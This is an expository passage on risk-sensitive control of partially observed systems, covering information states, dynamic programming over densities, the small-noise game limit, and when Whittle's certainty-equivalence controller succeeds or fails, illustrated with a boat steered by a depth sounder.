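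The investor needs more or less of the conditional distribution of the hidden factors depending on how expected returns vary with those factors. If expected returns are linear in the factors, the conditional mean can replace the hidden factors, a property called strict separation. If they are quadratic, the investor also needs the conditional covariance. If they are exponential and the conditional distribution is Gaussian, the mean and covariance are again enough.

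Even under strict separation, an investor who is not risk-neutral has to take the filter's covariance into account when computing the portfolio rule, because the conditional mean moves differently from the factors themselves, with a randomness that depends on that covariance. But the filter no longer depends on the investor's attitude to risk, so two investors with the same data and different values of $\mu$ can use the same filter.

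## The information state for nonlinear systems

The linear solutions work because a Gaussian weight stays Gaussian. The cost, the sensor reading and the dynamics each turn one quadratic exponent into another, so a vector and a matrix hold everything the controller needs from the past. With nonlinear dynamics or a nonlinear sensor, the weight can take any shape. James and colleagues solved the nonlinear problem exactly using Bensoussan and van Schuppen's change of probability law, which does not depend on the weight's shape. They worked in discrete time, where the proofs are short.

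### The problem

The state and the readings follow

$$x_{k+1} = b(x_k,u_k) + w_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = h(x_k) + v_k, \qquad k = 0,\dots,M-1.$$

The noises $w_k$ and $v_k$ are Gaussian with variance $\varepsilon$ in each component, independent of each other and from step to step. The initial state has a standard Gaussian density $\rho$. Each reading concerns the state one step earlier, so the controller chooses $u_k$ from $y_1,\dots,y_k$ without any reading of $x_k$ itself. It minimises

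$$J(u) = E\exp\left(\frac{\mu}{\varepsilon}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} L(x_k,u_k) + \Phi(x_M)\right]\right), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

The risk parameter defined earlier is therefore $\mu/\varepsilon$. James and colleagues write it as a ratio of two parameters because they later let the noise shrink while $\mu$ stays fixed. Their exact solution keeps both parameters fixed, so the formulas below take $\varepsilon = 1$.

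Suppose, for example, that the boat loses its satellite receiver and has only a depth sounder. The bed of the channel rises evenly from the centreline towards both banks, so the depth gives the boat's distance from the centreline but not which side it is on. In suitable units, $h(x) = |x|$ up to a cap at the banks, and no linear model approximates this well.

James and colleagues assume that $b$, $h$, $L$ and $\Phi$ are bounded and uniformly continuous, $b$ has a continuous derivative, the costs are nonnegative, and the controls come from a compact set. As stated, these assumptions exclude every instance of Whittle's problem, where the cost is quadratic and the control can be any vector. James and colleagues remark that the assumptions are stronger than necessary. For example, $b$ may grow linearly, and the process noise may have a state-dependent coefficient.

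Bounded costs also rule out breakdown, since the criterion can never exceed the largest possible cost, but the bound can largely determine the criterion's value. Suppose again that $x$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, the cost is $x^2/2$, and $\mu = 1$, so that the criterion is infinite. Capping the cost at 50 makes the criterion 8.7, and capping it at 200 makes it 18.6, although the expected cost is almost exactly 1 in both cases.

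### A law under which the readings are noise

The first step is the reference measure of the continuous-time solution, now in discrete time. The state moves exactly as before, the readings are independent Gaussian noise, and the likelihood ratio that recovers the true averages is

$$\Lambda_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \Psi(x_{j-1},y_j), \qquad \Psi(x,y) = \frac{\phi(y-h(x))}{\phi(y)} = \exp\left(h(x)\,y - \tfrac12 h(x)^2\right),$$

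where $\phi$ is the density of the measurement noise. Each factor compares how well a state explains a reading with how well pure noise explains it. If the sounder reads 2, the factor is 1 for a boat on the centreline, 4.5 for a boat one metre to either side, and 7.4 for a boat two metres to either side.

The cost then becomes an average under the reference measure, which we write $E^\dagger$:

$$J(u) = E^\dagger\left[\Lambda_M \exp\left(\mu \sum_{k<M} L(x_k,u_k) + \mu\,\Phi(x_M)\right)\right].$$

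This helps because the distribution of the readings no longer depends on the controls. The controls still affect the state, and the likelihood ratio accounts for the information the true readings contain about it.

The step uses Gaussian noise only to write $\Psi$ as an exponential. Any noise with a known density that is positive everywhere would work, and Baras and James follow the same steps for a system with finitely many states and outputs, using a uniform law for the outputs. The designer must know the model, since $\Psi$ contains $h$ and the noise density. For the linear problem, Collings and colleagues extended the idea by choosing a law under which the states are also independent noise, so the dynamics enter only through the likelihood ratio.

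### Weighting each state by its past cost

James and colleagues define the information state $\sigma_k$ as a density over the possible current states. In it, every history counts in proportion to its likelihood and to the exponential of its past cost:

$$\sigma_k(x)\,dx = E^\dagger\left[\mathbf 1\{x_k \in dx\}\; \exp\left(\mu\sum_{j<k} L(x_j,u_j)\right)\Lambda_k \;\Big|\; y_1,\dots,y_k\right].$$

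The density is unnormalised, so its total mass need not be 1. The mass equals the likelihood of the readings so far, relative to pure noise, multiplied by the conditional average of $e^{\mu \cdot \text{past cost}}$.

The information state obeys a recursion:

$$\sigma_{k+1}(z) = \int \psi\left(z - b(\xi,u_k)\right)\,\Psi(\xi,y_{k+1})\,e^{\mu L(\xi,u_k)}\,\sigma_k(\xi)\,d\xi, \qquad \sigma_0 = \rho,$$

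where $\psi$ is the density of the process noise. To derive it, follow the histories that are at $\xi$ at step $k$. The step adds the cost $L(\xi,u_k)$, so their weight grows by the factor $e^{\mu L}$. The new reading multiplies it by $\Psi$. The dynamics then carry them to $z$ with density $\psi(z - b(\xi,u_k))$, and the integral adds up the contributions from all $\xi$. The reference measure makes this simple. Because $y_{k+1}$ is independent of the state and of all earlier readings under that law, one can treat it as a fixed number while averaging over everything else.

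The recursion has the form $\sigma_{k+1} = \Sigma(u_k,y_{k+1})\,\sigma_k$, where $\Sigma(u_k,y_{k+1})$ is a linear operator. When $L = 0$, the factor $e^{\mu L}$ disappears and the recursion is the discrete-time version of the Duncan–Mortensen–Zakai equation, the standard equation for the unnormalised conditional density in nonlinear filtering. Dividing $\sigma_k$ by its total mass then gives the conditional density of the state.

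In the sounder example, suppose the first reading is 2, the cost of a step is $\tfrac12x^2$ plus a term in the control, and $\mu = 0.5$. Just before the boat moves, the weight of the offset $x$ is proportional to $\exp(2|x| - \tfrac34 x^2)$, which has a peak 1.33 metres to each side of zero. The cost factor moves the peaks out from 1 metre, halfway between the centre of the initial density and the reading. The controller therefore gives extra weight to large offsets, as in the linear case, but on both sides. The mean is zero by symmetry, one of the less likely positions for the boat.

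The ordinary conditional density is enough for an average cost, because the total cost is a sum whose terms each depend on the state at only one time. The survey *Information States in Control Theory* (James, 2012) shows this by conditioning each step's cost on the readings available at that step. This gives a sum of averages under the conditional density, which the controller can treat as a fully observed state.

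The expected exponential of a total cost, unlike the expected total itself, depends on the joint distribution over the whole path. Suppose that, given the readings, each of two past steps cost 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the two costs were always equal, the average of $e^{0.5 \cdot \text{total}}$ is $\tfrac12(1 + e^2) \approx 4.19$. If they were always different, the total was certainly 2 and the average is $e \approx 2.72$. The distribution at each step and the expected total are the same in both cases. The information state keeps the part of the joint distribution that matters by accumulating the exponential weight along the path.

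### Dynamic programming over densities

The next result in James and colleagues' argument expresses the cost through the information state alone. Condition the formula for $J(u)$ on all the readings, and the inner average is an integral against $\sigma_M$:

$$J(u) = E^\dagger\left[\int \sigma_M(x)\,e^{\mu\Phi(x)}\,dx\right].$$

The hidden state has disappeared from the problem. The controller now steers a "state" $\sigma_k$ that it can compute exactly, and pays only at the end. Independent noise $y_{k+1}$ with a fixed law drives this new state, so ordinary dynamic programming applies. Let $S(\sigma,k)$ be the smallest achievable value of the average above when the information state at step $k$ is $\sigma$. Then

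$$S(\sigma,k) = \inf_{u}\int \phi(y)\; S\left(\Sigma(u,y)\,\sigma,\;k+1\right)dy, \qquad S(\sigma,M) = \int \sigma(x)\,e^{\mu\Phi(x)}\,dx.$$

No running cost appears because the operator $\Sigma$ already multiplies it into the density. The average over the next reading uses the noise density $\phi$, whatever the state or the control. The true probabilities of the readings enter through the mass of $\Sigma(u,y)\sigma$, which is larger for readings that are likely under the current density.

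By the verification theorem, a policy is optimal among all policies that use the full record of readings if, at each step, it picks a control $\bar u_k(\sigma_k)$ that attains the minimum. Nothing in the record beyond $\sigma_k$ can therefore improve the control. The proof is by backward induction. At the last step, $S$ is the cost itself. If no policy can do better than $S$ from step $k+1$ onwards, then any control at step $k$ gives an average of at least the integral above, which is at least its minimum. Both inequalities become equalities for the minimising control.

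For the induction, James and colleagues use a second function $\nu_k(x)$, which, like Bensoussan and van Schuppen's $p$, collects the factors still to come from the state $x$. The integral of $\sigma_k\nu_k$ is again the same at every $k$. The expected cost from step $k$ under any fixed policy is therefore linear in $\sigma$, and at each $\sigma$, $S$ is the lowest of the values these linear functions take.

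It follows that $S(c\sigma,k) = c\,S(\sigma,k)$ for any positive number $c$, so multiplying the information state by a constant never changes the best control. A known past cost is such a constant, which is why it dropped out when the state was visible. $S$ is also concave. The value at a mixture of two densities is at least the same mixture of their values, because telling the controller which density applies cannot make it do worse.

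The equation also accounts for the value of the information that a control will produce, which was unnecessary in the linear theory. Suppose the boat is equally likely to be one metre left or right of the centreline, there is no current, and the sounder is nearly exact. Two corrections remain, with a reading of the new position between them. The cost is half the square of each correction plus half the square of the final offset.

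If the helmsman makes no first correction, the second reading does not help, the best second correction is zero and the cost is 0.5 for certain. If he first pushes the boat 0.1 metres to the right, the offset becomes 1.1 or −0.9, the sounder shows which, and he removes half of it. The total cost is then 0.31 or 0.21, with an average of 0.26. Every risk-averse helmsman prefers the push, since even the worse outcome is below 0.5. The push is worth making because it lets the sounder distinguish two positions that it could not tell apart before, although he has no reason to expect the push itself to bring the boat nearer the centre.

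In James and colleagues' model, the reading would arrive one step later, but the principle is the same. This is the dual effect, which does not occur when the dynamics and sensor are both linear. It needs no separate treatment here because $S$ at the next step is lower for densities that make later readings informative.

### Functions of functions

The solution is exact, but it does not provide a method for computing the controller. The forward half is manageable. In one dimension, a designer can store $\sigma_k$ as its values at 100 offsets, and each update takes about 10,000 multiplications, which a boat's computer could do between readings. The work grows quickly with the number of state variables.

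The backward half of the computation is far harder. The argument of $S$ is itself a function, so a table of $S$ needs an entry for every possible density. With 100 offsets and ten levels for each weight, that is $10^{100}$ entries, and the scaling property removes only one dimension. Computing each entry requires minimising over controls, with an average over readings inside the minimisation. Standard interpolation does not help much in a space this large.

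James and colleagues call the dynamic programming equation a "nonlinear infinite-dimensional recursion" and note that the same difficulty is well known for average cost, where the conditional density takes the place of $\sigma$. So the exponential criterion does not cause it. For practical use, they suggest looking for finite-dimensional controllers that perform nearly as well as the exact solution. This is hard to check because one can rarely evaluate the exact solution.

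In the linear problem, the density $\sigma_k$ is a Gaussian times a number, and Collings and colleagues show that $S$ is that number times the exponential of a quadratic function of the Gaussian's mean. The infinite-dimensional equation then reduces to matrix recursions. These recursions require certain matrices to be positive definite, and these conditions replace the boundedness assumption.

### When risk aversion goes to zero

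As $\mu$ goes to zero, the theory should turn into the ordinary theory of partially observed control, and James and colleagues prove that it does. The factor $e^{\mu L}$ tends to 1, so the information state tends to the unnormalised conditional density. For the value function, let $W(\sigma,k)$ be the value in the average-cost problem, which obeys

$$W(\sigma,k) = \inf_u\left\{\int \sigma(x) L(x,u)\,dx + \int\phi(y)\,W\left(\Sigma_0(u,y)\sigma,k+1\right)dy\right\},$$

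with $W(\sigma,M) = \int\sigma\Phi\,dx$ and $\Sigma_0$ the operator without the cost factor. They show that, for small $\mu$,

$$S(\sigma,k) = \int\sigma(x)\,dx + \mu\,W(\sigma,k) + o(\mu).$$

The proof is again by backward induction. We substitute the expansion for step $k+1$ into the equation for $S$ and replace $e^{\mu L}$ by $1 + \mu L$. Since $\int\phi(y)\Psi(x,y)\,dy = 1$, the first term yields $\int\sigma\,dx + \mu\int\sigma L\,dx$, and the terms of order $\mu$ add up to the equation for $W$. To recover units of cost, we must divide $S$ by the mass of $\sigma$ before taking the logarithm. Then $\tfrac1\mu\log(S/\int\sigma)$ tends to $W/\int\sigma$, the expected remaining cost.

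If the total cost always lies between 0 and $B$, we can calculate how small $\mu$ must be for the difference not to matter. For every policy, $\rho_\mu(C)$ is at least $E[C]$, and Hoeffding's lemma gives $\rho_\mu(C) \le E[C] + \mu B^2/8$. The policy that minimizes expected cost therefore has a value of $\rho_\mu(C)$ within $\mu B^2/8$ of the minimum. With $B = 10$ and $\mu = 0.01$, this bound is 0.125. A designer who can accept a gap this small might as well solve the expected-cost problem, which is also infinite-dimensional but has a much larger literature on approximations.

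### Continuous time

In continuous time the model in James's survey is, for a scalar state,

$$dx = f(x,u)\,dt + g(x)\,dw, \qquad dy = h(x)\,dt + dv,$$

with independent standard Brownian motions $w$ and $v$. Here it is easier to describe the information state by the number $\sigma_t(\varphi) = \int\sigma_t(x)\varphi(x)\,dx$ that it assigns to each smooth test function $\varphi$. It obeys a modified Zakai equation,

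$$d\sigma_t(\varphi) = \sigma_t\left(\mathcal L^{u}\varphi + \mu L(\cdot,u)\,\varphi\right)dt + \sigma_t(h\varphi)\,dy, \qquad \mathcal L^u\varphi = f\varphi' + \tfrac12 g^2\varphi''.$$

The operator $\mathcal L^u$ gives the average rate of change of $\varphi(x)$ as the state moves. The $dy$ term accounts for the observations. James prints this term with $h$ alone, which is right only for $\varphi = 1$. The $\mu L$ term is the only change from the ordinary Zakai equation, and it makes the weight at each state grow at the rate $\mu L$, so weight builds up where the cost is high. With linear dynamics and quadratic cost, the solution is the Gaussian weight that Bensoussan and van Schuppen found.

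James concludes that estimation is not separated from control, because the cost appears in the filter, whereas the 1994 paper uses "separated" in its weak sense. More generally, James says that the information state combines what the controller has learned with the controller's purpose.

The survey's other purpose is to extend the construction to quantum systems, such as a light field in a cavity with a detector at its output. The equation for the quantum information state has the same extra cost term, which James says appears to be new to physics. As of 2012, no information state was known for the case where the controller is itself a quantum device that receives the light without measurement. The signals at different times may then not commute, in which case no single experiment can assign values to all of them, and conditioning on the past may not be possible.

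The dynamic programming equation in continuous time is a differential equation for a function $V(\sigma,t)$ whose argument is a density:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \inf_u \tilde{\mathcal L}^{u} V = 0, \qquad V(\sigma,T) = \sigma\left(e^{\mu\Phi}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal L}^u$ is the average rate of change of $V$ as $\sigma$ follows the modified Zakai equation. It involves derivatives of $V$ with respect to the density. In discrete time one can simply compute $S$ backwards from the last step, at least in principle. In continuous time someone has to show that the equation has a solution and that the solution is smooth enough for the calculus to apply.

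This is why the continuous-time theory took longer. The formal calculation that James and colleagues published in 1993 left such questions aside. Baras, Bensoussan and Elliott still called the full justification of their results "a long range plan" in *Some results on risk-sensitive control with partial information* (1995).

Charalambous gave a rigorous verification theorem in *Partially observable nonlinear risk-sensitive control problems* (1997), for dynamics that are nonlinear in both the state and the control. Such a theorem proves that the control obtained from a solution of the dynamic programming equation is optimal, but it does not supply the solution. The paper also treats a sensor that reads a quadratic function of the state and so, like the depth sounder, cannot distinguish left from right. It shows that the estimation part is solvable for one particular cost criterion.

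A different route avoids the function of functions altogether. Charalambous and Hibey, in *Minimum principle for partially observable nonlinear risk-sensitive control problems using measure-valued decompositions* (1996), derived a counterpart of Pontryagin's principle by asking how the cost changes when the control changes slightly. Their conditions have three parts:

- the modified Zakai equation, which runs forward from the initial density,
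- an adjoint process $p_t(x)$, which solves a stochastic partial differential equation backward from the final cost,
- a Hamiltonian, which the optimal control minimises at each moment.

In the model above, where the control does not affect the sensor, the control enters the Hamiltonian only through $\sigma_t(\mathcal L^u p_t + \mu L(\cdot,u)\,p_t)$. The adjoint $\sigma_t$ measures how much a little extra weight at $x$ would add to the final cost, given the readings so far. It is the conditional average of the continuous-time counterpart of $\nu_k$.

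The advantage over dynamic programming is that $p_t$ is a function of the state, while $V$ is a function of densities. The designer follows one optimal path of $\sigma$ instead of preparing for every possible density. But $p_t$ must satisfy a condition at the final time while using only the readings up to time $t$, and it depends on the unknown control. The two equations are therefore coupled, and they are still infinite-dimensional. Conditions of this type are also generally only necessary, so a control that is not optimal may satisfy them. Charalambous and Hibey applied these conditions to linear tracking problems, which can be solved explicitly, and allowed the process noise to be correlated with the measurement noise.

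The "decompositions" in their title turn the modified Zakai equation into one without the jagged $dy$ term. Charalambous and Rezaei, in *Characterization of the Optimal Disturbance Attenuation*, use a version that is easy to check. Write the density as $\sigma_t(x) = e^{h(x)y_t}q_t(x)$. Itô's formula then cancels the $dy$ terms and leaves

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = e^{-hy}\left(\mathcal L^{u*} + \mu L - \tfrac12h^2\right)\left(e^{hy}q\right),$$

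where $\mathcal L^{u*}$ is the operator that moves densities as $\mathcal L^u$ moves test functions. For each recorded path of readings this is an ordinary partial differential equation, with $y_t$ as a known coefficient. It still has to be solved anew for every voyage, since the readings differ.

Some later work on minimum principles covers problems outside the scope of standard dynamic programming. *Risk-Sensitive Mean-Field Type Control under Partial Observation* (2014) treats systems whose dynamics depend on both the state and its probability law. In such problems, a plan that is optimal at the start may not remain optimal later, so the usual backward recursion does not apply directly.

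Both approaches assume that an optimal control exists. Charalambous and Rezaei state an existence result for continuous time, with proofs in a companion paper. They seek the controller that minimises the worst expected cost over all models within a fixed relative entropy of the nominal one. For a fixed weight $s$ on relative entropy, the problem becomes the exponential criterion with $\mu = 1/s$. They assume bounded coefficients, drift that is affine in the control, a compact convex control set, and a running cost that is convex in the control.

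The main device is to enlarge the set of controls by defining an admissible control as a joint probability law for the paths of readings and controls, under which future readings are independent of the controls so far. The set of such laws is compact and the criterion is lower semicontinuous on it, so some law attains the minimum. Such a law may use randomness beyond the readings, so the result as stated does not guarantee an optimal control that is a function of the readings alone.

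## Small noise: the limiting game and Whittle's approximate controller

The exact solution for nonlinear systems needs a table with an entry for every possible density, which no computer can hold. Whittle had already proposed a practical substitute in 1991, a controller that uses two functions of the state, one for the past and one for the future. He argued heuristically that it is nearly optimal when the noise is small. In 1994 James and colleagues rigorously derived the small-noise limit of the problem. The limit is a deterministic game, from which one can tell when Whittle's controller is close to optimal and when it is far from it.

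### How rare losses happen

Suppose the boat drifts without steering for four steps, and the current gives it a Gaussian push with variance $\varepsilon$ in each step. The probability density of the pushes is proportional to $\exp(-\sum w_k^2/2\varepsilon)$. The boat can end up two metres off the centreline through four half-metre pushes in the same direction, for which $\sum w_k^2 = 1$, or through a single two-metre push, for which the sum is 4. The density is higher for the four equal pushes by a factor of $e^{1.5/\varepsilon}$, which is about 3 million at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the boat very rarely ends up two metres out, but when it does, each push is typically within 9 centimetres of half a metre.

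Large deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with such events, shows more generally that when a rare event happens, it almost always happens in the least improbable way. We can write the density of a whole noise sequence as proportional to $e^{-D/\varepsilon}$, where $D$ measures the sequence's improbability. If the risk parameter is $\mu/\varepsilon$, the exponential criterion weights the sequence by $e^{\mu C/\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the cost it causes, so its contribution to the average is proportional to $e^{(\mu C - D)/\varepsilon}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the sequence with the largest $\mu C - D$ outweighs all the others together. This is the sequence with the greatest stress, $C - D/\mu$.

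The risk parameter has to grow as the noise shrinks for improbable losses to matter in the limit. With a fixed risk parameter and a bounded cost, the factor $e^{-D/\varepsilon}$ would dominate, and the limit would be ordinary control of a system without noise.

In Whittle's linear problem, replacing the average by the maximum of the stress is exact at any noise level. In a nonlinear problem the factor between the two varies with the controls, but usually far less than exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, so its effect on the criterion disappears as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

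### Whittle's maximum principle

Whittle published the principle for a fully observed state in 1990. It generalises Pontryagin's maximum principle, the classical set of conditions that an optimal path satisfies in deterministic control. In its simplest form, take the continuous-time system $dx = f(x,u)\,dt + \sqrt\varepsilon\,dw$, with running cost $L(x,u)$ and final cost $\Phi(x_T)$, and define

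$$\mathcal H(x,u,\lambda) = L(x,u) + \lambda^\top f(x,u) + \tfrac\mu2|\lambda|^2.$$

The path with extreme stress then satisfies

$$\dot x = f(x,u) + \mu\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = -\frac{\partial\mathcal H}{\partial x}, \qquad \lambda_T = \Phi'(x_T),$$

and the control minimises $\mathcal H$ at every moment. As in the Hamiltonian formulation of the linear problem, $\lambda$ is the marginal cost of the state and $\mu\lambda$ the imagined opponent's push. At $\mu = 0$ the opponent vanishes and Pontryagin's conditions remain.

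The 1991 paper extends the principle to a state that the controller sees only through readings $dy = h(x)\,dt + \sqrt\varepsilon\,dv$. For the time already past, the controller knows its own controls, and the readings add a term to the equation for $\lambda$:

$$\dot\lambda = -\frac{\partial\mathcal H}{\partial x} - \frac1\mu h'(x)^\top\left(\dot y - h(x)\right).$$

The two halves of the path have to meet at the present with the same $x$ and the same $\lambda$. Solving these equations involves following only a single path, so the work stays manageable even with many state variables. However, the solutions are paths where the stress is stationary, and a nonlinear problem may have several of these, only one of which has the extreme stress.

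### Two functions of the state

The other way to use Whittle's idea is to compute past and future stress for every state. This takes four steps in the discrete-time model of the previous section, $x_{k+1} = b(x_k,u_k) + w_k$ and $y_{k+1} = h(x_k) + v_k$.

1. Before the voyage, compute the future stress backwards from $f_M = \Phi$:
$$f_k(x) = \min_u\left\{L(x,u) + \max_w\left[f_{k+1}(b(x,u)+w) - \frac{|w|^2}{2\mu}\right]\right\}.$$
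Store the minimising control as $\bar u_k(x)$. It is the full-information control for small noise.
2. During the voyage, update the past stress with each reading:
$$p_{k+1}(z) = \max_\xi\left\{p_k(\xi) + L(\xi,u_k) - \frac{|z-b(\xi,u_k)|^2}{2\mu} - \frac{(y_{k+1}-h(\xi))^2}{2\mu}\right\}.$$
3. Find the minimum stress estimate $\check x_k$, the state at which $p_k(x) + f_k(x)$ is greatest.
4. Apply $u_k = \bar u_k(\check x_k)$.

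With 100 possible offsets, $f_k$ and $p_k$ are each a list of 100 numbers. For a linear system with quadratic cost, both functions are quadratic and the method reduces to Whittle's solution of 1981.

The update of $p_k$ is also a filter. When $L$ is zero, it finds, for each possible state, the history that explains the readings with the least total squared noise. James and colleagues identify this as Mortensen's minimum energy estimation, an existing method in control theory. The cost term biases the estimate towards higher-cost histories.

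Whittle wrote that he believed his arguments were the essential ones. James and colleagues called his results "not rigorous, but … very insightful", and his ideas guided later work.

### From integrals to maxima

To make the argument rigorous, James and colleagues start from their exact solution and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. The main tool is the Varadhan–Laplace lemma:

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\ \varepsilon\log\int e^{F(x)/\varepsilon}\,dx = \sup_x F(x).$$

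It holds if $F$ is uniformly continuous on bounded sets and decreases at least quadratically far away. A sum of two terms shows why. The quantity $\varepsilon\log(e^{3/\varepsilon} + e^{2/\varepsilon})$ is 3.31 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 3.06 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 3.000005 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It approaches 3 because the term with the larger exponent dominates the sum as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

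The lemma's use in the control problem starts with the information state, the density $\sigma_k$ that weights each history by its likelihood and by the exponential of its past cost. Write it as $\sigma_k = e^{\mu p_k/\varepsilon}$. One step of its recursion is an integral of $\exp(\mu/\varepsilon \times \dots)$, where the dots stand for

$$p_k(\xi) + L(\xi,u_k) - \frac{|z-b(\xi,u_k)|^2}{2\mu} + \frac1\mu\left(h(\xi)\,y_{k+1} - \tfrac12h(\xi)^2\right).$$

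Taking the logarithm of the integral, multiplying by $\varepsilon/\mu$ and applying the lemma gives a maximum over $\xi$. This is Whittle's update of the past stress without the term $-y_{k+1}^2/2\mu$.

The missing term comes from the other half of the solution. The exact dynamic programming equation averages over the next reading with the density of pure noise, which is proportional to $e^{-y^2/2\varepsilon}$. The lemma turns this average into a maximum over $y$, with a charge of $y^2/2\mu$. Moving the charge into $p_{k+1}$ completes the square, and the limiting value function $W$ obeys

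$$W(p,k) = \inf_u\,\sup_y\; W(p_{k+1},\,k+1), \qquad W(p,M) = \sup_x\{p(x) + \Phi(x)\},$$

where $p_{k+1}$ is the updated past stress for control $u$ and reading $y$. The lemma therefore does its work twice, once for estimation and once for control.

The estimates in the proof are not uniform for very large readings, so James and colleagues cut off the average over readings at a large radius $R$ and show that the rest is exponentially small. This works because $h$ is bounded, so the value grows at most linearly with the size of the reading, while the penalty grows quadratically. They prove that $\tfrac\varepsilon\mu\log S$, where $S$ is the exact value function, converges to $W$ uniformly on compact sets of functions $p$, but they give no rate of convergence.

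Campi and James had studied the limit for a fully observed state in discrete time, in a 1992 preprint published as a journal article in 1996. In that case, one application of the lemma per step is enough, and the limiting value is the function $f_k$ of Whittle's recipe. When the state is hidden, $W$ replaces $f_k$. The argument of $f_k$ is a state, while the argument of $W$ is itself a function.

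### The game that remains

The equation for $W$ is the dynamic programming equation of a game without randomness. Nature chooses the initial state, the disturbances $w_k$ and the measurement errors $v_k$. The controller sees only the readings. The controller minimises, and nature maximises,

$$\alpha(x_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(L(x_k,u_k) - \frac{|w_k|^2 + v_k^2}{2\mu}\right) + \Phi(x_M),$$

so nature pays $|w|^2/2\mu$ for each disturbance $w$ and the same price for each measurement error. As $\mu$ grows, disturbances become cheaper and the controller has to guard against larger ones. The function $\alpha$, which is also $p_0$, is what nature pays or gains by its choice of starting point.

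This last term vanishes in the limit if the initial density is a fixed Gaussian, as in the exact solution, because its logarithm times $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Nature may then start the boat anywhere without penalty. To keep the prior knowledge, the modeller has to make the initial density sharper as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, by taking it proportional to $e^{\mu\alpha(x)/\varepsilon}$.

The past stress $p_k$ is an information state for the game. James and colleagues prove a verification theorem like the one for the exact problem, so the controller needs no information from the readings beyond $p_k$. The form of the filter follows from the control problem and did not have to be guessed in advance.

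Like the exact solution, the game is therefore clear but difficult to solve. It has no probabilities, but $W$ still takes a function as its argument. For this reason, James and Baras (1995), who study the same game in robust control in *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, call their solution "doubly infinite dimensional". Whittle's recipe would remove this difficulty if it solved the game.

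### When the recipe solves the game

The worst-case cost that the recipe predicts can be too low, but never too high. For every $p$ and $k$,

$$W(p,k) \ge \max_x\{p(x) + f_k(x)\},$$

since the right-hand side, the recipe's prediction, is the value when the controller learns the state exactly at step $k$ and continues to see it. The certainty equivalence theorem of James and colleagues says that if the two sides are equal for every $p$ and $k$, then applying the full-information control to the minimum stress estimate is optimal for the game.

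To see what equality requires, write

$$G(x,u) = p(x) + L(x,u) + \max_w\left[f_{k+1}(b(x,u)+w) - \frac{|w|^2}{2\mu}\right].$$

The recipe chooses the state first and then the control, so its value is $\max_x\min_u G$. The controller in the game must choose $u$ without knowing $x$, so if the two values agree at step $k+1$, the game's value at step $k$ is $\min_u\max_x G$. The condition is therefore that $G$ has a saddle point, so that the two values are equal. In the linear problem, $G$ is convex in the control and, below breakdown, concave in the state, which guarantees a saddle point.

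Checking the theorem's condition directly requires knowing $W$, the function that the recipe is supposed to make unnecessary. Baras and Patel (1995), in *Reduced Complexity Output Feedback Nonlinear H∞ Controllers and Relation to Certainty Equivalence*, proved for the infinite-horizon version of the game that the saddle condition on $G$, which involves only the full-information value and the current past stress, is enough. They also showed that if some function $U$ satisfies $W(p) = \max_x\{p(x) + U(x)\}$ for every $p$, then $U$ must be the full-information value. So when the recipe fails, replacing the full-information value with another function of the state in the same formula cannot repair it.

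### When it fails

The condition can fail. James and colleagues cite a counterexample from Bernhardsson's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Topics in Digital and Robust Control of Linear Systems*, and conclude that the principle is not valid in general. Baras and Patel cite another simple example, which James published in 1994.

The boat with only a depth sounder is an example of how a failure arises. Suppose the latest sounding shows that the boat is one metre from the centreline, but not on which side, and one correction remains. There are no further disturbances, both sides have past stress zero, and the cost is $\tfrac12(x+u)^2 + \tfrac12u^2$, where $x$ is the boat's position relative to the centreline and $u$ is the correction.

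A helmsman who knew the offset $x$ would choose $u = -x/2$, at a cost of 0.25. The recipe therefore gives $p + f = 0.25$ at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, so the two tie for the minimum stress estimate. If the helmsman picks $x = 1$ and steers by $-\tfrac12$, the worst-case cost is 1.25, which occurs if the boat is at $x = -1$. The best choice in the game is not to steer, which gives a cost of 0.5 for either offset.

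The recipe can still give the wrong control when the tie is broken. Suppose the readings make the left-hand position somewhat less plausible, so that its past stress is lower by an amount $t$. The estimate is now unique, and the recipe gives $u = -\tfrac12$ however small $t$ is. The best control in the game is $u = -t/2$ as long as $t$ is at most 1, so the two agree only when $t$ reaches 1. For smaller $t$, the optimal helmsman steers in proportion to the evidence, while the recipe's helmsman commits fully to the slightly more plausible position.

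Shrinking the noise does not help either. In the earlier example of a tie, with equal probabilities and a risk parameter of $\mu/\varepsilon$, not steering is optimal at every noise level and gives a criterion of 0.5. The recipe gives 0.87 when $\mu/\varepsilon$ is 1, 1.18 when it is 10, and 1.25 in the small-noise limit.

If a second correction and another sounding remain, the recipe fails in a different way. It steers a third of a metre to one side, which happens to reveal where the boat is, but its worst-case cost is 0.5, the same as for never steering. With a nearly exact sounder, the small exploratory push from the previous section can bring the worst case close to 0.25. Learning the boat's position therefore still has value in the small-noise limit, even though the limiting game has no probabilities. The recipe leaves out this value because its future stress is calculated as if the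 controller will see the state anyway.

### Estimates that are sets

In these examples, problems arise when several states share the greatest stress. James and colleagues already treat $\check x_k$ as a set of states, and they regard this lack of uniqueness as an essential difficulty of the nonlinear problem that a better filter would not remove.

In continuous time, *Min-max certainty equivalence principle and differential games* extends the principle to nonlinear games with a variable end time, provided that the problem of maximising past plus future stress has a unique solution. In the paper's example, the certainty-equivalent controller is optimal in a region where the solution is unique, and a different kind of controller is optimal in a region where it is not. According to the lecture slide *Certainty Equivalence*, the value function $\max_x\{p(x)+f(x)\}$ satisfies the game's dynamic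 programming equation where the maximiser is unique.

This is because a control applied for a very short time hardly changes anything, so a state that is ahead by any margin stays ahead. In discrete time, one control acts for a whole step, and a small lead can become a large deficit before the controller can act again. The boat with one correction left therefore needs a margin of 1, not just a unique estimate.

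In *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games*, the ordinary certainty-equivalence principle can still hold when there are several worst-case disturbances, as long as they all lead to the same state trajectory. For cases where the worst-case trajectories differ, the paper proposes a generalised form of certainty equivalence.

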